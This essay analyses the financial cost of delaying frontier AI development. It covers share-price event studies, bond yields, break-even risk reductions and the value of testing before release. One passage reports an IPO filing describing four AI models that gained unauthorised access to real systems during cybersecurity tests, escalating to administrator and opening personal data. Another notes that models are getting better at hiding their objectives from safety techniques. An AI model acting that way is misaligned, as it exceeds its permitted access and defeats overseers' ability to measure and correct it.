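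### Competition law, verification and China

When rivals agree to hold back their products, customers have less choice and may pay more. Competition law exists largely to prevent such agreements, even well-intentioned ones. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every developer would avoid the problem, since the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

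Any limit also needs verification. In the two-developer example, A gains $178 billion by secretly continuing while B waits. A fine would deter this only if it exceeded that amount, or twice that amount if A had an even chance of escaping detection. Early detection is more practical. If evaluators inside A discovered the breach after a month and B then resumed work, A's lead would be one month instead of six. This is why Amodei calls evaluators with continuing access the key step for verification and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

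China is harder to include. Amodei wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls. In an essay on how competition with China might look by 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid squandering it. Lifland replies that the necessary slowdown would last many years, far longer than the American lead.

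On Raschka's index, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the American frontier in early December. If American developers stopped improving their public models and Chinese developers kept their present pace, the Chinese models would draw level in about three months. They might take longer, because developers that learn from American models would have less to copy. If American developers slowed down instead of stopping, their lead would also last more than three months. But the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain is four to eight times as long as the present gap, and American developers could hardly take that much time without China's cooperation or a much larger lead in computing.

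## How share prices responded to calls for a slowdown

A valuation model's estimate of the cost of a delay depends on the model's assumptions. Share prices offer a separate check, because investors trade when a slowdown starts to look more likely. One test was on Monday, 14 September 2026, the first trading day after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX backed slower development. Anthropic's shares provided another on 30 November, when the company announced an actual delay.

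### How an event study works

An event study estimates the value of a piece of news from the part of a price change that the wider market does not explain. The analyst uses the share's beta to estimate how far it would have moved with the market, and subtracts that from the actual change:

abnormal return = actual return − beta × market return

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, fell 3.4% on 14 September, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 0.48%. If Nvidia's beta is 1.5, the market accounts for 0.7 percentage points of the fall and the abnormal return is −2.7%. This estimate slightly understates the effect, because Nvidia and other AI companies make up a large part of the index.

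The analyst has to know when investors learned the news, so that the price change falls inside the period studied. The news must also surprise them. If investors already think a slowdown is 60% likely, an announcement that makes it certain moves the price by only 40% of the slowdown's full effect on it. Finally, no other large news should arrive at the same time. Researchers who study dozens of events can relax this condition because unrelated news tends to average out across them, but an analyst studying a single Monday cannot.

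### 14 September 2026

Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, so the change in share prices from Friday's close to Monday's close includes the whole first reaction.

The calls for a slowdown were only partly a surprise. In the previous week an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning, and his colleague Evan Hubinger had put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), a Chinese news report. Still, few investors can have expected three rival chief executives to agree in public within a weekend.

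The table shows the day's share price moves. The American closing figures come from APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026) and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). The Asian figures come from Sunil's *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (2026).

| Shares | Change on the day |
|---|---|
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | −10% |
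| Arm, Marvell and Applied Materials (chip designers and equipment) | −7.1% to −9.7% |
| SK Hynix (memory chips) | More than −6% |
| Samsung Electronics | More than −4% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% |
| S&P 500 technology sector | −1.67% |
| Nasdaq Composite index | −0.56% |
| S&P 500 | −0.48% |
| S&P 500 communication services sector | +2.79% |
| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta (cybersecurity) | +12% to +14% |

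Prices looked different earlier in the day. Shares in Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, all slipped before the American market opened. By 11:26 a.m. in New York, Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%, while Amazon was down 1.6%, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. A widely used index of chip shares was down almost 6%, and shares in companies that rent out AI data centres were also falling. The Nasdaq was down 1% at one point, nearly twice its loss at the close.

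Alphabet and Meta dominate the communication services sector, which finished 2.79% higher, so together they probably gained more by the close than they had by late morning. Marvell fell further, from a loss of 5% to 6% in the morning to at least 7.1% at the close, even though the wider market recovered during the afternoon.

### Why suppliers fell and some of their customers rose

Chipmakers earn their revenue from other companies' investment in data centres. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if AI progress slowed, the big cloud companies could stop building and "just digest what they have". The cloud companies' revenue could keep growing while their investment fell. Luria compared this to Amazon after the pandemic, when the company built fewer warehouses and its cash flow surged.

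If the five technology firms that planned to invest about $755 billion in 2026 cut that by a fifth, they would keep about $151 billion in cash that would otherwise go to their suppliers.

But higher cash flow this year does not by itself make a company more valuable. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million. If the cash it will earn is worth $90 million today, the owner gains $10 million by cancelling it. If that cash is worth $130 million, the owner loses $30 million by cancelling. So investors who bought Alphabet for Luria's reason were assuming its next data centres would be worth less than they cost.

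That assumption makes more sense if the whole industry slows down. A cloud company may build a data centre with a poor return to avoid losing customers to a rival that builds one. If every company stops building, each saves the money and keeps its customers.

The analyst Dan Ives offers another explanation, in which spending does not fall. If OpenAI and Anthropic slow down, Meta and other developers can use the time to catch up. Meta's shares would then have risen because investors expected it to take business from the leaders, which is the risk a developer runs by delaying alone. Both explanations fit the rise in Meta's shares, but they have opposite implications for chipmakers, and the fall in chip shares favours Luria's explanation.

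The performance of cybersecurity shares suggests that investors were reacting to more than the proposed slowdown. Amodei had warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Companies that sell protection against such attacks gain from that warning whether or not AI developers slow down. Some of the fall in other shares may also reflect fear of the attacks. An event study cannot separate the effect of the danger from that of the proposed response when investors learn of both on the same day.

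### Oil, interest rates and the days that followed

Investors had plenty of other news to react to. Brent crude traded above $108 a barrel in the morning and settled at $105.68. The yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and the thirty-year yield reached 5.38%. Traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates two days later.

Higher interest rates alone could have lowered share prices. If the example developer's discount rate rises from 10% to 10.1%, its value falls by 2.1%, about as much as if all its cash flows came nearly three months late. A drop in a developer's share price caused by a small move in the bond market can therefore be mistaken for the effect of a safety delay.

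Interest rates could easily explain the fall in the Nasdaq. The index had already lost 1.02% on 1 September, well before the essay, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 26 Points as Tech Leads the Selling* (2026). But rates don't explain the differences between companies well. A higher discount rate should have hurt Alphabet and Microsoft along with the chipmakers, and it wouldn't explain why cybersecurity firms gained 12% or more.

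The next day, 15 September, the S&P 500 fell another 0.52% and the Nasdaq another 0.84%, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026) attributes this to growing agreement among banks that the Federal Reserve would raise rates. The Fed's decision was due that Wednesday, so price changes later that week are weak evidence of how investors responded to the calls for a slowdown. Changes over longer periods are even weaker evidence. By 30 November the Nasdaq was 6.5% below its level of 14 September, but by then investors had also reacted to the midterm elections, new tariffs and a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive.

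### From a price change to the cost of a delay

Even a clean abnormal return would not equal the cost of a slowdown, because the news on 14 September only made one more likely. The expected price change is

change in price = change in probability × cost if it happens

Suppose the slowdown news caused all of Nvidia's −2.7% abnormal return. Investors might have raised their estimate of the probability of a slowdown by 10 percentage points and expected one to reduce Nvidia's value by 27%, but a 50-point increase and an expected loss of only 5.4% would have produced the same return.

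Several analysts thought the probability of a slowdown had changed little. Luria pointed out that no developer had announced a halt to training and said "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down". Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS called the debate a considerable new risk for chipmakers but did not expect a massive slowdown, because the leading developers had recently committed to large new investments. President Trump rejected Amodei's call the same day, which made a government-imposed slowdown less likely.

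It is also unclear whose costs the share prices measure. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares in September, and SpaceX, which did, also sells rocket launches and satellite internet. SoftBank was perhaps the closest substitute for OpenAI. If its OpenAI stake made up half its value and nothing else changed, a 10% fall in SoftBank would imply a 20% fall in OpenAI, as much as a postponement of more than two years would cause. But SoftBank is also the majority owner of Arm, whose shares fell sharply in New York later that day. Altman had also confirmed that OpenAI would not go public until 2027, so SoftBank would have to wait longer to sell any of its stake on the stock market. These factors could cause a 10% fall without any large change in OpenAI's expected cash flows.

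The expected effect on a developer's shares was small in any case. A one-year postponement lowers a developer's value by 9.1%, so if the essay raised the probability of such a postponement by 10 percentage points, the shares should have fallen by 0.9%, too little to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading.

### Anthropic's shares after the November essay

The announcement of 30 November avoids two of these problems. Anthropic had been a listed company since 19 November, and the delay was definite. Amodei said the company had moved the start of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. If all of Anthropic's cash flows arrived six weeks late, the company would lose 1.1% of its value.

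The shares instead rose 15.9% that day, according to the Associated Press's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). The company had about 18 billion shares, so the rise added roughly $260 billion to its value. The shares did not fall back afterwards, and they reached a record high on 4 December.

The rise in Anthropic's shares does not show that investors like delays. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026), written while the shares were still trading, warns that the timing does not establish a cause. Technology shares were rising generally, and a Morgan Stanley strategist said that day that the market's correction was over. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which had not postponed any training run, rose 11% and 10.2%, according to 24/7 Wall St.

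Part of the gain was also a recovery from the shares' fall below their offer price. Tangermann's *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (2026) reports that the shares lost 8% on 25 November alone, when inflation came in higher than expected. On 27 November, the last trading day before the essay, they rose 10.98% while the Nasdaq rose 2.31%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026).

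Anthropic's shares had not traded long enough to estimate their beta well. If they always moved 4.75 times as much as the Nasdaq, as they did on 27 November, the index's 1.4% gain on 30 November would explain almost 7 percentage points of the rise and leave an abnormal return of about 9%. With a beta of 1.5, the abnormal return would be almost 14%.

The larger problem is noise. If the daily moves in Anthropic's shares have a standard deviation of about 8%, an effect of 1.1% is far too small to detect from one announcement. An analyst would need more than 200 similar announcements before the average effect was twice its standard error.

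In the same essay, Amodei also proposed federal rules that would bind Anthropic's rivals as well as Anthropic, and investors may have valued those. They may also have been relieved that the delay did not follow a security incident. The price change combines their reactions to all of this. At most, it is evidence that investors did not see a six-week delay as a disaster, because a loss of 20% or 30% would have been hard to miss even on a good day for technology shares.

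### What interest rates reveal about expectations of AI

Bond prices allow a different kind of test because the payments on a safe government bond do not depend on how well an AI company does. A change in the bond's price mostly reflects a change in the rate at which investors discount the future.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected AI to transform the world soon would push up long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In a simple version of the standard theory,

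real riskless rate = impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption + yearly risk of extinction

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its usefulness as people get richer. If γ is 2 and expected growth rises from 2% to 5%, the rate rises by six percentage points. People who doubt they will be alive later have as little reason to save as people who expect to be rich. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

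Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, look for changes in these expectations around model releases. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. They track US government bond yields for 15 or 30 trading days on either side of each date, including the days before release because outside testers sometimes had the model early. To test whether chance could explain the results, they draw 5,000 sets of random dates and measure how often these show equally large changes.

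Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. After correction for the number of bonds tested, the probability of such a result by chance is 3.9% for the shorter period and 13.2% for the longer one. The declines came mostly around 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Around the other 13, yields changed less and did not rise.

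This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument implies about good news for AI. In the simple theory, the average release in Andrews and Farboodi's study lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because they set γ at 2.

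Other explanations don't require investors to have become gloomier about growth. AI may shift wealth towards rich households that save more, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) raises a more direct objection. It confirms the original finding but shows that yields rose by roughly 0.1 points around the typical release of an open-weight model. With both kinds of release included, the total effect is hard to distinguish from zero. The first version of the result also implied, as Björkegren notes, that the releases of 2023 and 2024 had together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 points, from an average of about 4.25%, which is a lot to attribute to a few product launches.

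Yields did not rise around the disappointing releases, so the data do not support reversing the result to infer that delayed releases raise interest rates. If a delay did raise the example developer's discount rate by 0.1 points, it would lower the developer's value by another 2.1%.

Safe bond yields also exclude the premium that shareholders require for risk, which could rise as those yields fall. In Caleb Maresca's model, the premium rises from 6% to over 20% as the riskless rate falls, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Postponing all of a company's cash flows by a year would reduce its value by 16.7% at a discount rate of 20%, compared with 9.1% at a rate of 10%.

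## What a delay can buy for shareholders

A delay makes a developer more valuable if it prevents losses larger than the cost of waiting. Such losses can come from failures short of a global disaster. PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes says in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that he sees AI models going rogue less as science fiction than as an operational risk, one that grows as developers give AI agents more autonomy and access to real systems. He expects failures to hurt investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers.

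### What Anthropic told investors could go wrong

According to Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Anthropic's registration statement of October 2026 contains 69,800 words on risk, about 30% of the filing. Meta's had 15,600. Anthropic tells investors that people inside and outside the company fear that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti objects that the filing covers such harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. Registration statements are written that way, and shareholders count such harms the same way when they calculate their own returns.

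The filing also describes how four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. One model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour "are incomplete" and that people have already got around them.

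How much weight these warnings deserve is open to dispute. An article on the website The State of AI points out that talking about existential risk used to do Anthropic little harm and even helped its brand, whereas a company is legally liable for what it tells investors in a prospectus. But companies are mostly held liable for leaving risks out, so their lawyers have good reason to include them all. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. In any case, investors can't tell from a long list of risks how likely any of them is.

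Investors had three weeks to read about the four intrusions before they paid $83 a share. Either they thought incidents of this size hardly affect the company's value, or they had already allowed for them in the price. To pay for itself, a delay probably has to prevent something much worse.

### How a safety failure reaches shareholders

The next table gives the example developer's loss from five kinds of failure. The sizes are assumptions, chosen to make the failures comparable with the costs of delay.

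| Failure | Assumed effect | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | A payment of $50 billion today | 2.8% |
| Lost customers | 5% of cash flows lost from year 4 | 5.2% |
| Forced withdrawal | All cash flows six months late | 4.7% |
| Harsh regulation | Growth of 3% instead of 4% in years 11 to 20 | 5.6% |
| Catastrophe | No further cash flows | 100% |

Insurance would normally cover part of a liability. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that after a catastrophic incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be able to pay. Shareholders would then bear the cost up to the full value of their shares, and victims would bear the rest. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic also tells investors that opponents in court could quote its past warnings about AI. A developer that had described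 a danger and released the model anyway would presumably have a harder time in court than one that had waited.

Customers might leave after a failure, but a developer's safety position can also drive them away. Nolan recounts that Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic tells investors that the dispute could lead other customers to postpone purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

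A large enough loss of customers could also cause a debt problem. According to Mills, Anthropic warns that missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements, bring forward its debt repayments and endanger its access to computing power. In this way, a failure that cuts revenue by 20% or 30% could reduce the value of shareholders' stakes by a far larger percentage.

The third row resembles the US government's interruption of Fable 5. The order came on 12 June and covered Anthropic's two most powerful models, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay from that month. The essay distinguishes this from a "governed pause", in which a developer stops before release on terms set in advance. A forced withdrawal takes away a product customers have already built into their work, so it probably does more damage than a chosen delay of the same length.

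Even so, the risk of a withdrawal rarely justifies a delay by itself. A six-week delay costs 1.1% of a developer's value, and an order forcing a six-month postponement costs 4.7%, so the delay would have to lower the chance of such an order by about 23 percentage points to break even.

Rolfes doesn't regard ordinary regulation as much of a hurdle for Anthropic. Rules written in a hurry after an accident could be a bigger one, and they would probably apply to every developer, including those that had been careful. A permanent increase in security spending can also be expensive. A company that keeps $30 of every $100 in revenue as free cash flow would lose 6.7% of that cash flow if it had to spend another $2 on security.

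### The break-even risk reduction

A delay can lower these risks by giving safety work time to catch up with model capabilities. Anthropic concedes in its filing that the capabilities of its models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

The comparison of benefit and cost starts with ruin, an event that leaves shareholders with nothing. Let V be the developer's value if ruin does not occur, p0 the probability of ruin without the delay, and p1 the probability with it. Without the delay, the shares are worth (1 − p0) × V on average.

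A delay of d years divides the company's value by (1 + r)^d. It may also remove a fraction s of the value permanently, because rivals win some of the developer's customers. With the delay, the shares are therefore worth

(1 − p1) × (1 − s) × V / (1 + r)^d

The delay breaks even when the two amounts are equal. V cancels, which leaves

(1 − p1)(1 − s) = (1 − p0)(1 + r)^d

The break-even risk reduction is the difference p0 − p1 that satisfies this equation. The table gives it in percentage points for a 10% probability of ruin and a 10% discount rate.

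| Delay | No permanent loss | 5% of value lost permanently |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| 3 months | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 | 9.4 |
| 1 year | 9.0 | Cannot break even |

For shareholders to break even on a three-month delay, it must lower the probability of ruin from 10% to 7.8%, a reduction of 2.2 points. Permanently losing 5% of the company's value as well would add almost five points to the required reduction, more than twice as much as the wait. If the developer instead lost 5% of its cash flow at first and half of the shortfall disappeared each year, the total required reduction would be only about 2.4 points.

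A delay cannot reduce a risk below zero, so there is a limit to how long shareholders should be willing to wait. With no permanent loss, even a delay that removed the whole risk would have to be shorter than:

- 2.5 months if the probability of ruin is 2%
- 13 months if it is 10%
- 3 years if it is 25%

The last two probabilities are the ends of Amodei's range for the chance that AI destroys humanity, according to Nolan. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work. Under the break-even formula, delaying all cash flows by two years can pay for itself only if the risk is at least 17.4% and the delay eliminates it. This threshold would be lower if developers kept selling existing models during the delay.

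A permanent loss also sets a minimum risk of ruin needed to justify a delay. If even the shortest delay would cost the developer 5% of its value, that risk must be at least 5%.

The same formula works for failures short of ruin if p0 and p1 stand for the expected share of value lost. A 20% chance of an incident that destroys a quarter of the company counts as 5%. The formula assumes that the danger comes soon after the release. If ruin came only in year 15, shareholders would already have received some of the cash, so preventing the ruin would be worth less to them.

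### Risks that return every year

Some dangers do not pass once a model has been released safely. If a developer keeps building more capable systems, it may face a new chance of ruin every year. Call this yearly probability h. The cash flow due in year t then arrives only if the company has survived t years, so its expected value falls by a factor of (1 − h)^t. For small values of h, this has almost the same effect as adding h to the discount rate, and the terminal value becomes roughly

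TV = FCF_(N+1) / (r + h − g)

Removing a yearly risk of 1% from the example developer lowers the denominator from 7% to 6% and raises the terminal value by about 17%, from $3,120 billion to $3,640 billion. The value of the whole company rises by a larger percentage, because the company must also survive the ten years before the terminal date. If the 1% risk applies from the first year, removing it raises the company's value by 25%, from $1,444 billion to $1,809 billion.

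Some people at Anthropic fear a risk of at least 1% a year. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% over ten years, for example, works out to slightly more than 1% a year.

A delay that permanently reduces a yearly risk needs to reduce it only slightly to break even. For the example developer, a three-month postponement breaks even if it cuts the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points, and a one-year postponement if it cuts the risk by about 0.4 points. Such small reductions are enough because the developer's cash, weighted by present value, arrives after an average of about 24 years. Over that time, a yearly risk of 0.1 points accumulates and puts about 2.4% of the company's value at risk.

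The terminal share affects the value of a lasting safety gain but not the cost of a postponement. Waiting a year costs 9.1% whether the cash is due soon or late. But if a company expected its cash after two years on average, removing the same 0.1-point risk would be worth only 0.2% of its value. A high terminal share makes lasting safety gains more valuable for the same reason that it makes lasting losses of growth more expensive.

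Few delays are likely to produce a gain that lasts forever. Three months spent fixing a flaw in one model may do nothing for its successor. Removing a 1% yearly risk for three years raises the example developer's value by about 3%, compared with 25% if the risk never returns. A delay is more likely to produce the larger gain if researchers use it to develop methods that also work on later models, such as a reliable way to detect hidden goals. Someone who doubts that a short pause could permanently slow a company's growth should be equally doubtful that it could make the company permanently safer.

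### Waiting for information

The break-even formula assumes that the developer fixes the length of the delay in advance. In practice it can wait, learn something and then decide, and that freedom has its own value, as it did for the developer with the $100 billion data centre. Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), conclude that a company should take an irreversible step only if the expected gain exceeds the value of the option to wait, which the step destroys.

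Releasing a model is partly irreversible. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that someone has downloaded or stolen, and switching the model off does not undo an attack.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the example developer's new model has a serious flaw, and that releasing the model with the flaw would destroy half the company's value. The developer can release it now or test it for three months. The tests find 80% of such flaws and never raise a false alarm. Repairing a flaw takes another six months.

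| Decision | Outcome | Probability | Value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | No flaw | 90% | 1,809 |
| Release now | Flaw | 10% | 905 |
| Test first | No flaw | 90% | 1,767 |
| Test first | Flaw found and repaired | 8% | 1,684 |
| Test first | Flaw missed | 2% | 883 |

The developer is worth an average of $1,719 billion if it releases the model now and $1,742 billion, 1.4% more, if it tests first. If it instead committed to nine months of extra work whatever the tests found, it would remove every flaw but be worth $1,684 billion, less than if it released the model at once. Testing first raises the average value because the developer accepts the long delay only in the 8% of cases where it knows it has something to repair.

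The advantage depends on how good the tests are. If they found only half of the serious flaws, the developer would do slightly better to release immediately. Test quality is a concern because Anthropic says in its filing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline" as a result. A developer that waits without running tests that could change its decision gains no option value.

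Rivals can also remove the benefit of testing. In this example, the benefit disappears if the company permanently loses 1.4% of its value to them during the three months. In the standard theory, an investor with an exclusive right to a project can be patient, but an AI developer has no such right, and competitors may sign up its customers while it tests.

Restricted access is a compromise that brings in some revenue during the wait and lets the developer learn from real use, which laboratory tests may not replace. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, called Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos unusual for a company preparing to go public, but said it "could pay off in the long run". Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between then and its listing, but its revenue was growing so fast that nobody can tell whether the decision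 helped.

### Whether the discount rate already includes the risk

An analyst who lowers expected cash flows for the chance of ruin and also raises the discount rate because AI is dangerous counts the same risk twice. Expected cash flows should already include the outcomes in which the company fails, and the risk premium in r covers only the share's tendency to move with the market.

Analysts often add one or two percentage points to the discount rate, r, for dangers they have not modelled. Suppose the example developer's proper discount rate is 9% and an analyst has raised it to 10% to allow for ruin. The company then appears to be worth $1,809 billion, which is about right if the yearly risk of ruin is close to 1%. If a delay removed that risk permanently, r should fall back to 9% and the value should rise 26% to $2,283 billion. An analyst who kept r at 10% would count the cost of the delay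 but not this benefit, which can make the delay look worse than it is. An analyst who raised r and also modelled the risk separately would count it twice and undervalue the company.

Double counting is harder to avoid with human extinction. In the theory that Chow and colleagues use, the riskless interest rate already includes the yearly risk of extinction. An analyst who takes that rate from bond yields and then reduces the cash flows for extinction may be counting the risk twice without knowing it. Extinction would also cost investors everything else they owned, so the risk of it gives them no reason to prefer other shares to Anthropic's, as the risk of a disaster that ruined only Anthropic would.

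A market price already includes investors' estimate of the danger. If investors who bought at a $1.5 trillion valuation assumed a 10% chance of ruin, Anthropic would be worth about $1.667 trillion without that risk. Removing it could then add at most $167 billion, or 11%, before subtracting the cost of the delay. If they ignored the risk, a delay that removed it would not raise the price until they began to account for it.

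### When a rival can cause the same disaster

Shareholders gain nothing from their own company's caution if a competitor causes the catastrophe anyway. Anthropic argues in its Responsible Scaling Policy that the overall danger depends on every developer, and that if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. In that case p1 could be higher than p0, and the delay would cost shareholders money and make them less safe.

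Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, so the argument is a prediction. It is also convenient for a company that doesn't want to stop. But the first part follows from arithmetic. Suppose four developers contribute equally to a 10% risk of a catastrophe that would ruin them all. If one of them makes its own models perfectly safe, the total risk falls by only 2.4 points, to 7.6%. Its shareholders could break even on a delay of at most a little over three months. If all four did the same, their shareholders could break even on a delay of 13 months.

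The objection is much weaker for ordinary failures. If Anthropic's model breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital will sue Anthropic, and customers who leave will probably go to OpenAI or Google. A developer that delays on its own can reduce these losses whatever its rivals do. The delay may be worth more if a rival has an accident in the meantime and nervous customers look for an alternative. So a developer's shareholders have a reason to pay for some safety work even if its rivals don't, but a much longer wait to avoid a shared catastrophe makes financial sense to them only if the other developers wait too.

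### Probabilities that nobody can measure

Amodei's range of 10% to 25% is a personal judgement about the risk to humanity as a whole. The probability that one release ruins one company could be far lower, or it could be higher if lawsuits and defaults are more likely than extinction. No developer has a record of past catastrophes from which to calculate p0. Insurance premiums can't provide an estimate either if insurers are unable to cover such a loss, as Anthropic warns they may be.

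The required reduction in risk is not very sensitive to p0. For a three-month delay without permanent losses, it is 2.3 percentage points if p0 is 5% and 1.8 points if p0 is 25%. It matters more to know how much the delay changes the risk. For less serious failures, developers could collect some evidence on this by counting how many dangerous flaws extra weeks of testing found in earlier models, and how many turned up only after release.

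For a catastrophe, the estimate of p0 − p1 will remain largely a guess. No evidence available today can show whether three more months of testing would lower a 10% risk of ruin by one point or by three, but a shareholder who believes the first should oppose the delay and one who believes the second should support it.

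## Why society's price of delay differs from the shareholders'

A discounted cash flow valuation includes only the money that reaches investors. It leaves out most of the damage a catastrophe would do to other people, so it can overstate the cost of a delay to society. It also leaves out most of the benefit users get from AI, and that omission leads it to understate the cost.

### Harm beyond the shareholders' stake

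Shareholders have limited liability. If their company owes more than it owns, they lose their shares and nothing else.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a developer's AI does $10 trillion of damage and the claims bankrupt the company. The expected damage is $100 billion. If the developer were Anthropic, valued at the offer price of $1.5 trillion, its shareholders would expect to bear only 1% of that value, or $15 billion. A three-month postponement that removed the risk would cost them $35 billion, so they would do better to refuse it. Tougher courts would not change this, because shareholders lose nothing more once the claims exceed the value of the company.

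Smaller harms can also stay off a developer's books, because many victims never sue. Chakravorti has compiled a register of 103 AI risks with the charity Oxfam. It includes a fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people in the Netherlands and the traumatic work of Kenyan moderators who labelled toxic content. He wants Anthropic to publish a "Public Risk Statement" about such harms alongside its prospectus, and argues that shareholders may eventually bear some of the costs. A good valuation would include the part they bear.

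### Benefits that the developer doesn't collect

Users usually gain far more from an invention than its makers do. Human Progress' *Doomslayer July 2026* (2026) cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep roughly 2% of the social value of their innovations. If Anthropic kept the same share, a value of $1.5 trillion to its shareholders would imply a value of $75 trillion to society. At the same 10% discount rate, postponing all of this value by a year would cost shareholders $136 billion and society as a whole about $6.8 trillion.

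The $6.8 trillion estimate is very rough. Nordhaus's figure is an average, and a developer with strong pricing power might keep a much larger share. If Anthropic kept 20%, society's loss would be about $680 billion. The calculation also assumes that nobody else could supply the same benefits. If Anthropic delayed alone, its customers could turn to OpenAI or Google, and would lose only the difference in value between Anthropic's model and the next best one.

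Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates customers' losses more directly, with a model of a single developer that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research on stronger models. The developer may reach each level of capability at most 12 months later than it would at full speed. It first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the full-speed development path. Because its computing power doubles every six months, starting a year late lets it follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half.

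In one version, all the computing power that development doesn't need continues to go to safety. Customers lose all the value of the first two years' service but only 13% of the value over five years, since most of that value comes late. The probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. In another version, with 7.5 months of safety research at the start, customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value.

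These results suggest that delay is worth much more than it costs, but the 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan also leaves open how much lost service a given reduction in risk is worth.

### Losses that are gains for a rival

When customers leave a delayed developer for its competitor, the developer's shareholders lose money and the competitor's shareholders gain it. In the earlier example with two identical developers, A loses $173 billion by delaying alone for six months, but B gains $94 billion. Their combined loss is $79 billion, less than half of A's loss.

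If both delay, each loses only $84 billion, but their combined loss rises to $168 billion. Users lose more too, because neither company has a newer model to offer. Coordination therefore lowers the price of delay for each developer but raises it for society. Coordinating may still be the better choice, because a shared delay can reduce a shared risk by much more than one developer's delay would.

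A transfer to a less careful rival can also increase the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the developers most worried about catastrophe and about a rival's weak safeguards have the strongest incentive to race.

The same paper works out when a planner acting for both of two developers would release artificial general intelligence (AGI). The value of the AGI, V, must exceed

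V* = (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π

where I is the cost of the investment, π the probability that the release goes safely, and D the loss to each developer if it doesn't. Suppose I is $100 billion, D is $1,000 billion and π is 90%. The planner requires a prize of at least $333 billion. A developer that expected to win the whole prize and ignored its rival's loss would count D once and release the AGI for $222 billion. Even the planner's figure is too low for society, because it includes no harm to anyone except the two developers.

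### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction a planner should accept for faster growth. In his simplest model, running an advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. The planner chooses how long to run it.

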